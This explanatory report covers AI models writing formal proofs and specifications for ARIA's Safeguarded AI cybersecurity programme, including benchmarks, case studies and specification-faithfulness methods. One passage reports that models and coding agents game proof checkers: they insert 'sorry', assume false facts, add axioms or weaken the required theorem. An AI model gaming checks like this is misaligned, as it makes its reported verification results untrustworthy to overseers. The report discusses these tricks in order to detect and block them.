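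The budgets also suggest that teams will need AI. ARIA expects a typical blue team to have two to four people and to work for 10 to 15 months. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, a small operating-system core and one of the best-known verified programs, took about 27 person-years. At that rate of roughly 340 lines per person-year, four people would verify about 1,700 lines in 15 months. Even without AI, experienced teams might now work faster than the seL4 team did, but probably not fast enough to verify a series of production-grade components in that time.

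In the call, ARIA states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because the kernel checks every proof. ARIA requires teams to publish all their specifications and proofs, although they keep ownership of the software. Outsiders can therefore check the results without access to the model that produced them.

But ARIA also lists specification among the tasks in which AI may play an essential part, and a kernel can't check whether a specification is the right one. Applicants have to explain how they will ensure that they prove "the claim that matters in practice". This requirement, the red team and the publication rule are the programme's main protections against a plausible but inadequate specification from a model.

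ARIA leaves the choice of models to the teams, in line with Ammann's advice to take whatever they can get. In the call, it cites Anthropic's Claude models as evidence of how quickly AI can find vulnerabilities, but it doesn't require Claude or any other product. A year earlier, the plan was for a single organisation to fine-tune the programme's models under strict security. Blue teams also write shorter applications, of up to 5 pages, compared with the 30 to 50 that ARIA expected from applicants for the £18m.

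ARIA has since funded eight projects with £22m, slightly more than the call's budget. They cover both hardware and software, and ARIA says they range "from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices". The project on containing agents returns to a more modest version of a goal in the 2024 plan, since it deals with what an agent can reach rather than every consequence of what it does.

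The competition is still open. ARIA reviews new proposals in quarterly batches and expects to fund a small number of them. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, gave 31 October 2026 as the next cut-off. Teams that join late will start with the models available then, and the programme's dependence on any particular AI company will vary by team.

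## Proofs and verified code written by general-purpose models

The general-purpose models available to ARIA's cybersecurity teams often get proofs wrong. But a proof checker can reject every failed attempt, so a team needs only one of many attempts to succeed.

### The propose-and-check loop

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version of the loop behind nearly all of this work. Vericoding means having an AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. A script gives the model a file containing the specification, the definitions it refers to, and gaps for the code and the proof. The model returns text for each gap. The script searches this text for known ways of cheating, inserts it into the file and runs the proof checker. If everything passes, the script keeps the file and stops. Otherwise it sends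 the attempt and the error messages back to the model for correction. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, usually five.

Suppose a model is trying to prove that the infusion pump's function never returns a dose above the limit. It correctly splits the proof into two cases, but in both it uses the fact that the limit is less than or equal to itself. Lean rejects this in the first case, where the goal is to prove that the requested dose x is at most the limit. The error message shows the goal, and Lean can list the available hypotheses. One of them is exactly the goal, so the model can replace the faulty command with "assumption", which makes Lean look for the goal among the hypotheses.

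More recent experiments usually run the loop through a coding agent, which can call the checker at any time. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave their agents tools for querying Lean during a proof and for searching its mathematical library for useful theorems. This is closer to how people write Lean proofs, with constant feedback on what remains to be proved, whereas the models in the vericoding experiments got feedback only five times per task.

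Checking for cheating is necessary because a model can satisfy a proof checker without completing the task. In Lean, it can write "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. In Dafny, another language for verified programs, it can assume something false, which lets it prove anything, or replace the required property with "true". Bursuc and colleagues blocked all of these. They also anticipated that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in another, so that the checker would ignore the specification in between, but no model tried this.

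A year later, *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) reported that coding agents still added axioms to get past hard problems, or weakened the theorem they were supposed to prove. The comparator tool detects both changes.

### Retries

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5 per cent chance per attempt, 60 attempts give 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. A model that is wrong 19 times out of 20 would be a poor adviser, but it can be a fairly reliable prover if a checker picks out its correct answers. Reaching a 95 per cent chance takes roughly 3/p attempts, so a model with a 1 per cent chance per attempt would need about 300.

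Retries also increase the chance of getting a false proof past a faulty checker. If one attempt in a thousand exploited a loophole, 60 attempts would have about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one that did. A project that relies more on retries therefore needs a stricter checker.

Real attempts are not independent, because the same model given the same prompt tends to try the same approach and fail at the same point. A success rate of 5 per cent is also usually an average over many problems. The model might solve every problem in about one attempt in 20, or it might always solve 5 per cent of the problems and never solve the others, in which case 60 attempts achieve no more than one. Some tasks may be close to hopeless for any model. In CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks, Sosso and colleagues found two that depend on open mathematical conjectures.

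In the vericoding tests, nine models attempted the Lean tasks, and the best of them solved 18 per cent. Together they solved 27 per cent, counting a task as solved if any model solved it. They would have solved about 49 per cent if each model's successes had been spread over the tasks at random, but the models tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

Yao and colleagues found a similar limit when they gave provers a budget of up to $30 for each of 427 problems. With GPT-5.6-Terra, both OpenAI's coding agent Codex and a simpler prover that rewrites its proof after each failure improved relatively little after the first $5 per problem. Most of the additional spending went to more of the same kind of work, which was discarded.

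Attempts that build on each other can do better than independent ones, since the model can use the error messages and keep whatever it has already proved. CoCo-Prover, built by Yao and colleagues, also records which goals are still open and which lemmas (intermediate results) each of them needs. It first tries Lean's built-in automation, which requires no model, on the easier goals, and sends harder ones to a language model. If a proof gets stuck, the system can propose a lemma that several goals could share. If a lemma is false, the system discards only the work that relied on it. Without the component that proposes lemmas, CoCo-Prover cost 42 per cent more to run and solved 27 of 30 test problems instead of all 30.

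### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues work at MIT and the Beneficial AI Foundation, which develops open-source tools for software verification. Their benchmark contains 12,504 formal specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. They took the tasks from programming puzzles, documentation for mathematical software and earlier benchmarks. Most tasks call for a single function, and solutions are typically under 100 lines. Off-the-shelf models solved 82 per cent of the Dafny tasks, 44 per cent of the Verus tasks and 27 per cent of the Lean tasks.

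These scores combine the results of nine models, so a task counted as solved if any of them produced a file that passed the cheating check and the proof checker within five rounds, or ten for the hardest set. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best single model in Dafny, solving 67.5 per cent of tasks, and GPT-5 was the best in Verus, with 31 per cent, and Lean, with 18 per cent. Ammann's cybersecurity call quotes the combined scores as what off-the-shelf models can do, but no single model came close to those scores in Verus or Lean.

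The scores also exclude tasks that failed a quality check and about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications. GPT-5 alone solved 38 per cent of those Lean tasks. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9 per cent of the specifications too weak and another 15 per cent badly translated from another language. Those solutions are valid, but they solve a different task from the one the original author intended.

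Dafny is easier for models largely because it automates more of the proof. Both Dafny and Verus send the claims that need proof to a solver, a program that automatically settles many routine questions of logic and arithmetic. The model mainly has to add hints, such as a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. In Lean, the model has to write much more of the proof.

Verus is harder than Dafny because it verifies ordinary Rust code, in which numbers have a fixed size and can overflow. It is also newer, so models have seen less of it in training. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that developers had trained their models on Lean mostly with mathematical theorems and much less with proofs about programs. Differences between the tasks don't fully explain the gap. On versions of tasks from a single source, the earlier benchmark VERINA, the models together solved 87 per cent in Dafny, 47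 per cent in Verus and 25 per cent in Lean.

One group of Lean tasks used what was then a new feature for reasoning about programs. The models solved under 8 per cent of these, compared with 78 per cent of the Dafny versions, and Bursuc and colleagues attribute the low score to the feature being new. This suggests that models may also struggle with the new modelling language that Safeguarded AI is designing.

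Bursuc and colleagues also tested whether adding a plain English description of each program's purpose improved results. On the VERINA tasks, the descriptions made no significant difference, and results were slightly worse on average. For short tasks like these, the formal specification seems to contain everything the models can use. However, all nine models had learned to program from general text, so the experiment can't show whether a prover could work without that training.

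Proving that existing code is correct is easier than writing new code along with its proof. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) said that success at this easier task had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. The figures come from DafnyBench, a set of 782 Dafny programs with the hints for the solver removed. They aren't strictly comparable, because the 68 per cent was the score of one model, Claude 3 Opus, in June 2024, while the 96 per cent combines the results of seven models in 2025. The best single model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 89 per cent, so the single-model failure rate still fell by about two thirds in little more than a year.

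### Scores in 2026

CLEVER, which is also part of the vericoding benchmark, gives the fairest comparison between the 2025 and 2026 models. The nine models of 2025 together solved 8 per cent of its tasks. In 2026, Sosso and colleagues gave the same 161 tasks to agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5. In one attempt per task, the Claude and GPT-5.4 agents each wrote a program and proved it correct for about 65 per cent of the tasks, and the Kimi agent did so for 48 per cent.

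Many of the remaining failures were due to errors in the benchmark. The agents found faulty specifications in 80 tasks, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. On the 78 tasks without such defects, Claude succeeded on 90 per cent, GPT-5.4 on 92 per cent and Kimi on 68 per cent. The faulty specifications must also have lowered the scores in 2025. CLEVER's full test is harder because the model must also write the specification and prove it equivalent to the official one. The best score on this test rose from 1 task in the original evaluation to 59.

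The agents' tools probably account for part of the improvement. In January 2026, Zhang ran Claude Opus 4.5 on VERINA without an agent loop and concluded that language models "aren't great at writing Lean proofs out the box" (*Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark*). Yao and colleagues reported that by October, Codex using GPT-5.6-Terra could prove 87 per cent of the VERINA programs correct. Codex also used a newer model, so these two results aren't enough to determine how much of the gain came from the loop.

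Yao and colleagues tested two systems, Codex and CoCo-Prover, on five Lean benchmarks, using the same model, GPT-5.6-Terra, in both. Both systems received the theorems and any code the theorems referred to, and had to write only the proofs. Two of the benchmarks, CLEVER and AlgoVeri, don't include finished programs, so the researchers had another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, write the programs and then checked them by hand.

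| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | CoCo-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | 161 | 91.9% | 100% |
| VERINA | 189 | 87.3% | 100% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 67.5% | 89.6% |
| NTP4VC | 300 | 85.3% | 89.3% |
| Vero | 43 | 2.3% | 53.5% |

The first three benchmarks consist of single functions. NTP4VC contains individual proof obligations generated from larger programs. Vero is much closer to real software, because each task covers a code repository in which many theorems share definitions and lemmas. Codex tried to handle everything at once and solved only one of the 43 Vero tasks. CoCo-Prover solved 23 with the same model and 26 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

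De Moura argues that the main barrier to verified software is now the tools around the models, not AI capability. The Vero results partly support him, since better organisation raised the same model's score from 1 task to 23. But the model also matters. With the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash, CoCo-Prover solved all of VERINA but only 14 per cent of Vero. Even the best combination left 17 of the 43 Vero tasks unsolved. By the end of that month, Vals AI's leaderboard included newer models from OpenAI and Google, so the Vero scores probably understate what was possible by then.

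Short tasks may no longer need a frontier model. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, a post on a forum for the programming language Ada, reports that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on a desktop computer solved 25 of 26 tasks. The tasks were Dafny specifications translated into SPARK, a version of Ada for verified programs. The set is small, but the result suggests a team could do some of this work without depending on any provider.

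### The zlib port

Lean-zip, the Lean version of the compression library zlib, is the best-known case of a general-purpose model verifying real software. ARIA cites it to justify its cybersecurity call. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean (the Lean FRO), ran the experiment with Claude. The version that Claude proved correct was designed to be readable. In February 2026, de Moura wrote that work was still under way on a faster version and a proof that the two are equivalent.

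According to de Moura, Claude needed "minimal human guidance" and no special tools. His essay doesn't give the version of Claude or the length of the proof. The main theorem has a size limit only because Claude gave its functions a step counter, which programmers call fuel, and the limit ensures that the counter never runs out. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the computer scientist who blogs as kirancodes describes testing lean-zip by having another Claude agent attack it. He first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up when it learned that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that bombard software with malformed inputs, for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs, they found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

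They did find two other bugs. One was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs use for memory management and other tasks. The runtime could be made to reserve about 23 bytes and then write far more data than would fit. The other was in lean-zip's archive reader, which unpacks ZIP files and isn't covered by any of lean-zip's theorems. A 156-byte file that listed the size of its contents as several exabytes could crash the program, because it tried to reserve that much memory.

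The proof also doesn't make the C version of zlib that people actually use any safer. Its developers are still fixing memory errors, and zlib's web page, *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, lists one that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer. Claude Opus 5.5 found another bug on the list. People would have to replace the C library with the Lean one to benefit from Claude's proof.

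### How much people still do

The human share of the work varies a lot between projects. It was smallest in a project described in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026), in which ten agents running Claude built a small programming language inside Lean in a weekend. They produced about 7,400 lines, with 52 theorems covering five compiler optimisations and properties such as memory safety, and left no proof incomplete. De Moura wrote none of the code, but when one agent got stuck, he told it to read the documentation for a Lean tactic, which was enough to get it going again.

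Starting from scratch helped the agents, since they could design the language to suit their proofs. Existing code may have to change before a model can verify it. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives an example from Zstandard, a newer compression format. The blog's author wrote a decompressor in Lean and wanted to prove four properties of the tables it uses for decoding, including that every entry leads to another valid entry. Several language models, which he doesn't name, could each prove all four in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota on a $20 monthly subscription. But they had to rewrite the code that builds the tables, because he had written it in a step-by-step style that is hard to reason about in Lean.

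The proof covers only the tables, and the decompressor runs ten times slower than the standard one. To make it faster, he and the models also tried to prove that fast machine code was equivalent to the Lean functions, but they succeeded only for tiny functions. Still, 20 minutes is very little for work of this kind. The engineers who verified seL4 spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the software.

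Larger proofs have needed more human help. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. The proof is 39,000 lines long, according to slides from the Lean project. Claude repaired broken proofs, extended existing patterns to new cases and handled routine cases. Sergey still had to come up with new proof strategies, and the part about function calls took two days. The whole project took 27 working days, and he estimated that it would have taken five to six months without AI.

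When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was new, a researcher at the verification company Galois described a similar division of labour in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. He wrote that the agent could complete many complex steps alone but needed him as a "project manager" to get through a whole formalisation. By early 2026, agents needed much less management for a small new language, but an expert still had to supply the main ideas for the Move proof.

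### Signal

The most ambitious of these projects is the attempt to verify Signal, the encrypted messaging app. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark said his team was working on what would be "the first ever formally verified messaging app". On 20 April 2026, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO turned the work into a public challenge called Signal Shot (Cryspen, *Software Verification in Lean*, 2026). In *Signal Shot Pre-Launch*, de Moura (2026) compares it to the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which volunteers checked a difficult modern theorem in Lean.

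The app's core is in Rust, so the tool Aeneas first translates each function into Lean. People then state what the function should do as a theorem, and coding agents can write the proof. Lean checks that the proof is valid, and people check that it is readable, fast to run and easy to maintain. Tegmark (2026) describes this division of labour in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* but does not name the models the agents use.

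His main example is a theorem about a function in a library for elliptic-curve cryptography. The library stores each large number as five 64-bit numbers, and the code is so heavily optimised for speed that it's hard to tell whether it is correct. The theorem is that the function returns a number equal to the input modulo a fixed prime, and that the result and each of its five parts stay within certain bounds. Lean has accepted a complete proof.

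This is a small part of the job. The first stage is to verify individual functions and, separately, the abstract protocols that keep messages secret. The next is to show that the code follows the protocols. Later stages cover the management of chat sessions and how the protocols work together. In April 2026 the project was still in the first stage, and Tegmark was asking for help with specifications and proofs for functions as basic as addition and subtraction in SPQR, the newest part of Signal's defence against quantum computers.

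Cryspen, a company that verifies cryptographic software, had already proved some properties of the core of SPQR. Those proofs run automatically when Signal's engineers change the code, and warn them if the change might make the program crash. But according to Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, verifying the full Signal codebase is "still some distance away".

Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, also translate production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, but they use two specialised systems, Aristotle and Aleph, instead of general coding agents for the proofs.

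### Safeguarded AI's Creators

Safeguarded AI's own Creators have so far shown fewer proofs and less verified code written by general-purpose models. Ammann's programme lists 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active, without mentioning any AI-written proofs or naming any models. ARIA asked these teams to define the languages in which people, and later AI systems, would write world models, specifications and proof certificates. The intended result was a dissertation-length definition rather than verified software.

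Producing AI-written proofs is the job of the cybersecurity teams. Under the call's timetable, the first teams would start on 1 September 2026 and finish their first sprint in late October. ARIA expects each team to spend an average of up to £200,000 per sprint on computing, which is enough to attempt each proof many times. Their targets are production-grade components with many connected theorems, so Vero is probably a better guide to their prospects than the benchmarks that models have nearly mastered.

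## Specifications and world models drafted by language models

ARIA's cybersecurity teams may use language models to draft specifications as well as proofs. A proof checker gives much less protection against errors in the specification than against errors in the proof, because it accepts any valid proof, even of the wrong theorem.

Retries make unreliable provers useful, but they can make this problem worse. If a team has a model draft ten specifications and keeps the first one that a prover can satisfy, it will tend to keep a weak one, because weak specifications are easier to satisfy. Only someone who knows what the program is for can reject the weak specification. In software testing, a source of right answers is called an oracle, and *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) states that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

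### A specification for sorting

Suppose the infusion pump keeps a log of the doses it has delivered, and its makers want a function that sorts them from smallest to largest. They ask a language model for a specification, and it proposes that no number in the output be larger than any number after it. Lean should accept this program and proof:

```lean
def sortDoses (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

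theorem sortDoses_ordered (doses : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sortDoses doses) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function ignores the log and always returns an empty list. The theorem is that every pair of numbers in the output is in the right order, which is true because an empty list contains no pairs.

The makers might first require the output to contain the same numbers as the log. That rules out the empty list, but if the pump delivered doses of 5, 5 and 2, the function could still return 2 and 5. Also requiring the output to be as long as the log wouldn't be enough, because the function could return 2, 2 and 5. A doctor who added up those doses would think the patient had received 9 units instead of 12.

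Requiring the output to be a permutation of the log, so that each number appears exactly as often in both, fixes the specification. In Lean this is `List.Perm (sortDoses doses) doses`. For any log of whole numbers, only one output is both ordered and a permutation of the log.

Logic alone was not enough to find this repair, because someone had to know that two doses of 5 are separate events and that a doctor needs to count both. If the list had held email addresses for a newsletter, dropping the repeats might have been right. If each entry also had a time, the makers would have to decide whether equal doses must stay in the order the pump delivered them, because the word "sort" doesn't specify this.

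Lahiri gives an example of an ambiguous request. A user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might want to keep one copy of each number, leaving 1, 2, 3, 4, or to remove every repeated number entirely, leaving 1, 3, 4. A typical language model writes code for the first reading without clarifying which one the user meant.

### Why drafting takes general knowledge

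Ammann's cybersecurity call includes six example targets, each with a sketch of a specification. One is the part of an SSH server that handles messages from people who haven't logged in. Administrators use SSH to control servers remotely, so a flaw in this part can give an attacker full control of a very large number of machines.

The rules for SSH are in RFCs, which are internet standards written in English. RFC 4253 covers the encrypted connection and RFC 4252 covers how users prove who they are. In the call's sketch, the server must either process each input as the standards allow or reject it. No malformed message may corrupt its memory, and it may open a session only after an authorised user has completed a valid login.

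Turning the standards into logic requires many decisions about what their authors meant. For example, RFC 4252 states that a server "should" silently ignore further login requests once it has accepted one. In RFCs, "should", unlike "must", allows exceptions for good reasons, so whoever drafts the specification has to decide whether a server that answers a further request breaks the rule. The drafter can't settle such questions by checking how existing servers behave, because researchers who formalised parts of SSH found that even mature implementations could violate the standard.

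The standards also leave out things that matter for security. The call requires the server to behave correctly however its tasks overlap, including when the operating system interrupts it with a signal. It cites regreSSHion, a 2024 flaw in how a widely used SSH server handled the signal for a login timeout. A specification that described only the messages in the RFCs could miss such a flaw.

Lahiri describes a precedent for part of this work, 3DGen, in which several AI agents translate the prose of RFCs into specifications in a specialised language. The system generates test messages to find errors in each draft, and a verified compiler turns the final version into a parser, a program that reads incoming messages. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard network formats. However, a message format is simpler to specify than a login procedure, in which the right response depends on everything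 that came before.

Another of the call's targets, a control plane for WireGuard, has no standard to translate. WireGuard makes encrypted tunnels between devices, and many organisations use it to build private networks. The control plane is the software that tells each device which others it may contact and gives it the necessary keys and routes. According to the sketch, only authorised devices may learn about or reach the resources that the organisation's policy permits, and this must remain true as administrators enrol devices, replace keys and revoke access.

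Revocation is hard to specify. Suppose an employee loses a laptop and an administrator revokes it. A model might draft the rule that a revoked device never appears in the control plane's list of authorised devices. The control plane satisfies this rule as soon as it deletes the entry, but a file server that was offline at the time still has the laptop's key and will accept a connection from it. The call lists this kind of out-of-date configuration as a threat.

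The opposite rule, that no device holds a revoked laptop's key at any time after the revocation, is impossible to satisfy because messages take time and some devices are unreachable. One workable compromise is for each device's configuration to expire after a fixed period unless the control plane renews it. A ten-minute period limits what a thief can do, but cuts everyone off if the control plane is down for longer. Choosing the period requires some idea of how often people lose laptops and how much harm an outage does. Once someone has chosen it, a prover can work on the resulting theorem without that information.

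Other targets need less knowledge of the world. The specification for a verified proof-checking kernel is that every theorem the kernel accepts follows from the axioms of a precisely defined logic. A model trained only on mathematics might be able to draft that. A checkpoint for an AI system's outputs also needs less, because the team would prove only that every output passes through a fixed series of checks, not that the checks work. This specification is easy to formalise, but it leaves the judgement about which outputs are harmful to an unverified filter.

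### Levels of world model and specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al.) ranks ways of producing world models and specifications by how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges |
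| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system |
| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-drafted, that experts audit in full | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
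| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in every context |

AI drafting with a full human audit is level 3 for world models and level 5 for specifications. An audited AI-drafted specification ranks above a hand-written one that covers only a few convenient properties, but below a comprehensive hand-written one.

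One of the paper's methods for producing a world model is to have a language model write a probabilistic program, which describes a process involving chance. Dalrymple and colleagues think this could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. They expect the main difficulty to be making the predictions accurate enough.

They also argue for using a pretrained model for this job because a language model trained on human-written code may write world models that people can read. A system trained without human code might produce an equally accurate model that nobody could audit, which would rule out level 3.

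World models often have to include people, who are hard to predict. For the infusion pump, the model might need to cover what a nurse does when an alarm sounds. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviours instead of predicting one. The nurse might silence the alarm, stop the pump or enter a new dose, and the verifier would have to show that the patient is safe in each case. Auditors can read such a list easily, but the guarantee fails if the nurse does something that isn't on it. A drafter with broad knowledge of hospitals is more likely to include that case.

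### Measuring faithfulness

Lahiri proposes two measures of a specification, both based on tests that pair an input with a correct output. A specification is sound if it accepts the correct output in every test. To measure completeness, the tester alters the correct outputs to make wrong ones and calculates the share of these that the specification rejects. A team can apply both measures before anyone writes the program.

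In a hypothetical test, the log is [3, 1, 2] and the correct output is [1, 2, 3]. The tester makes four wrong outputs: the empty list, [1, 2], [1, 2, 2] and [3, 2, 1]. The specification that requires only sorted order accepts the correct output, so it is sound on this test. But it rejects only one of the four wrong outputs, so its completeness is 25 per cent. The repaired specification, which also requires the output to be a permutation of the log, rejects all four, so its completeness is 100 per cent.

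The flawed repair, which requires the output to be in order and contain the same numbers, also scores 100 per cent, because this log contains no repeats. The flaw shows up only if someone adds a test like 5, 5, 2 and tries 2, 5 as a wrong output. A high score is only as informative as the tests, and thinking of the right tests takes much the same knowledge as writing the right specification.

Even so, the measures have caught mistakes that experts missed. Lahiri applied them to Dafny specifications that GPT-4 had written and expert reviewers had already graded. The reviewers had graded as strong a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, so, as with sorting, an empty list satisfied it. The repaired version also requires the result to contain every element the lists share. Across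 the evaluation, the automated checks found three specifications with the wrong grade and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

These specifications were for short, self-contained functions. A test on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, is closer to ordinary software. Models received plain-language descriptions of functions and wrote conditions that the functions' outputs should satisfy. The conditions caught only one in eight of the bugs, but these included some that an older automatic tool had missed, so the conditions are a useful addition to testing. The study dates from 2024, and GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, so current models would probably catch more.

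The benchmarks for verified code also give some evidence about faithfulness. Bursuc and colleagues judged about a quarter of the specifications they inspected to be too weak or badly translated. In CLEVER's full test, where a model also writes the specification, the best result was 59 tasks solved, or 37 per cent, compared with roughly 65 per cent for agents given the specification.

The 37 per cent figure isn't a good estimate of how often models write faithful specifications. A model that writes a correct specification still fails the test if it can't complete the proofs. It can also fail because the official specification is wrong, as many of CLEVER's were. Matching a faulty official specification would count as a success.

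None of these figures comes from anything as complicated as an SSH server. Lahiri lists side effects, changing state and concurrency among the unsolved problems, and an SSH server involves all three. He also counts changes to existing software as unsolved, because the new specification has to fit with everything the old program was supposed to do. ARIA's teams will often face both difficulties.

### Checks on a draft

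In back-translation, a common check, a model turns the formal statement back into ordinary language, and a person or another model compares the result with the original request. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a version of this for world models, favouring those that a system can convert into ordinary language and back with little error. However, a model may recognise what the author was trying to write. Given the specification that requires only ordered output, it might report that the function sorts the list, which would hide the missing requirement. A second model that sees only the formal statement, with uninformative function names, would be less likely to make this mistake.

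Tests are easier for people to check than formal specifications, because they can judge an example without knowing any logic. TiCoder, developed by Lahiri and others, generates several candidate programs from a request and looks for inputs that give different outputs. The user then says whether a particular output is right. Suppose the user wants the elements that two lists share. TiCoder might show the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] with the output [2, 2]. If the user rejects that output, TiCoder discards every candidate that keeps repeats.

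In a small study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time when they used TiCoder, up from 40 per cent without it. The tasks were short, and the developers judged programs rather than formal specifications, which most developers find harder to read. Still, the 40 per cent figure is a reason for caution about any process that relies on people to read and approve a model's work without help.

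A team can apply the same idea to formal statements by having two models draft the specification independently. A prover then tries to show that the drafts are equivalent. If they aren't, an example on which they differ gives the team a specific question to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to generate such examples and to criticise proposed specifications. Agreement between the drafts is limited evidence that they are correct, because models trained on similar text may overlook the same condition. In the vericoding tests, the models tended to fail on the same tasks.

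A specification also gets a kind of test when other proofs rely on it. Suppose the pump's makers later verify a function that looks up a dose by searching the sorted log. The proof requires every dose in the original log to still be in the sorted one, but the theorem about order doesn't establish that, so the proof fails and someone has to find out why. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using this kind of test when training a translation model. They would count a translation as correct if a prover has proved the translated statement and it is as useful in later proofs as the original was in informal ones. This works better in mathematics, where results build on each other, than for a safety rule that no later proof uses.

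Experts still have to review whatever remains. ARIA plans to connect its teams with people who run critical infrastructure, because their operational knowledge is "essential to getting specifications right". In the call, Ammann also cites a report from Atlas Computing, *A Toolchain for AI-Assisted Code Specification, Synthesis and Verification*, as evidence that AI is changing formal verification. As its title indicates, the report treats specification as a separate task for AI assistance, alongside writing and verifying code.

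### What the Creators do with language models

Among Safeguarded AI's Creators, the start-up HASH has published the clearest account of using a language model to draft world models. It leads the programme's work on how people and AI collaborate, using its Petri net editor, Petrinaut.

A Petri net is a diagram of a process. Circles, called places, represent states or stocks, and tokens inside them represent individual items. Rectangles, called transitions, represent events that move tokens from one place to another. In a model of a vaccine supply chain, a token might represent a batch that moves from a factory to a lorry to a warehouse. Petrinaut uses an extended version in which each token carries data, events happen at random times, and quantities such as temperature change continuously.

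HASH's *Text-to-simulation* (2026) describes how Petrinaut's AI assistant builds such a model. The assistant first interviews the expert about the main states and events, what to measure, and which scenarios to explore. Where the expert is unsure, it can make a guess to be corrected later. It then draws the net and writes code for the rules, probabilities and rates of change. The editor reports any code that doesn't compile, and the assistant corrects it. The expert can then run simulations and audit, edit or approve the diagram. HASH doesn't name the language model behind the assistant, though it traces the work back to a 2020 demonstration with GPT-3.

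The automatic part of this loop catches broken code but not wrong facts about the supply chain. HASH rightly argues that because a Petri net has a precise meaning, whether it captures the process correctly is "a question with a real answer", but that answer comes from the expert. The assistant's guesses are a particular risk, because a number it made up looks the same in the finished net as one the expert supplied.

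One of the programme's own example models shows what such an error can look like. The ARIA SgAI Notebook (2026), a collection of posts by the programme's researchers, describes a Petri net of a truck fleet that tracks 19 pieces of data per truck, including brake, engine and tyre wear. According to the post, EU Regulation 561/2006 limits drivers to nine hours of continuous driving, so the model stops dispatching a truck at that limit and makes the driver rest for 11 hours. But nine hours is the regulation's ordinary daily driving limit. Drivers must also take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, which the post doesn't mention.

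The difference matters for the model's motorway route, which is 420 km long. At 80 km an hour the journey takes more than five hours, so a real driver would have to stop on the way. The post doesn't state whether a person or an AI system wrote the rule. Either way, the model would compile and run, and a prover could show that every simulated driver obeyed the rule, even though real drivers following the same schedule would break the law. Someone who knew the regulation, or a language model that had read it, could catch the mistake.

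HASH also gives an example of a safety specification, for a vaccine shipment that is running late while its container warms up. The controller must never:

- deliver a batch that has failed its quality checks or still needs them
- choose an action that increases the risk of the batch getting too warm
- move stock from a higher-priority destination to a lower-priority one
- break the approved rules for handling and transport.

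A controller that never delivered anything could satisfy the first rule, much as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification. HASH addresses this with a separate objective, which is to minimise waste, delay, cost and the risk of shortages. This objective favours delivering vaccines, but the guarantee covers only the prohibitions. For the guarantee to also cover a region running out of vaccine, someone has to add a fifth rule against it.

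Verifying such models is still difficult. For a simple Petri net, software can list every state the process could reach and show that none is forbidden. This method does not work directly when tokens carry continuous quantities such as temperature, and extending formal guarantees to those models is an open research problem, according to the notebook. HASH's richer models currently support mainly simulations and probability estimates.

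HASH has a second project, Brunch, on helping people express their intentions as specifications. HASH's *Research* page describes Brunch's subject as "faithful intent representation", which is the problem that a proof checker can't solve. HASH hasn't published any measurements of how faithful the resulting specifications are.

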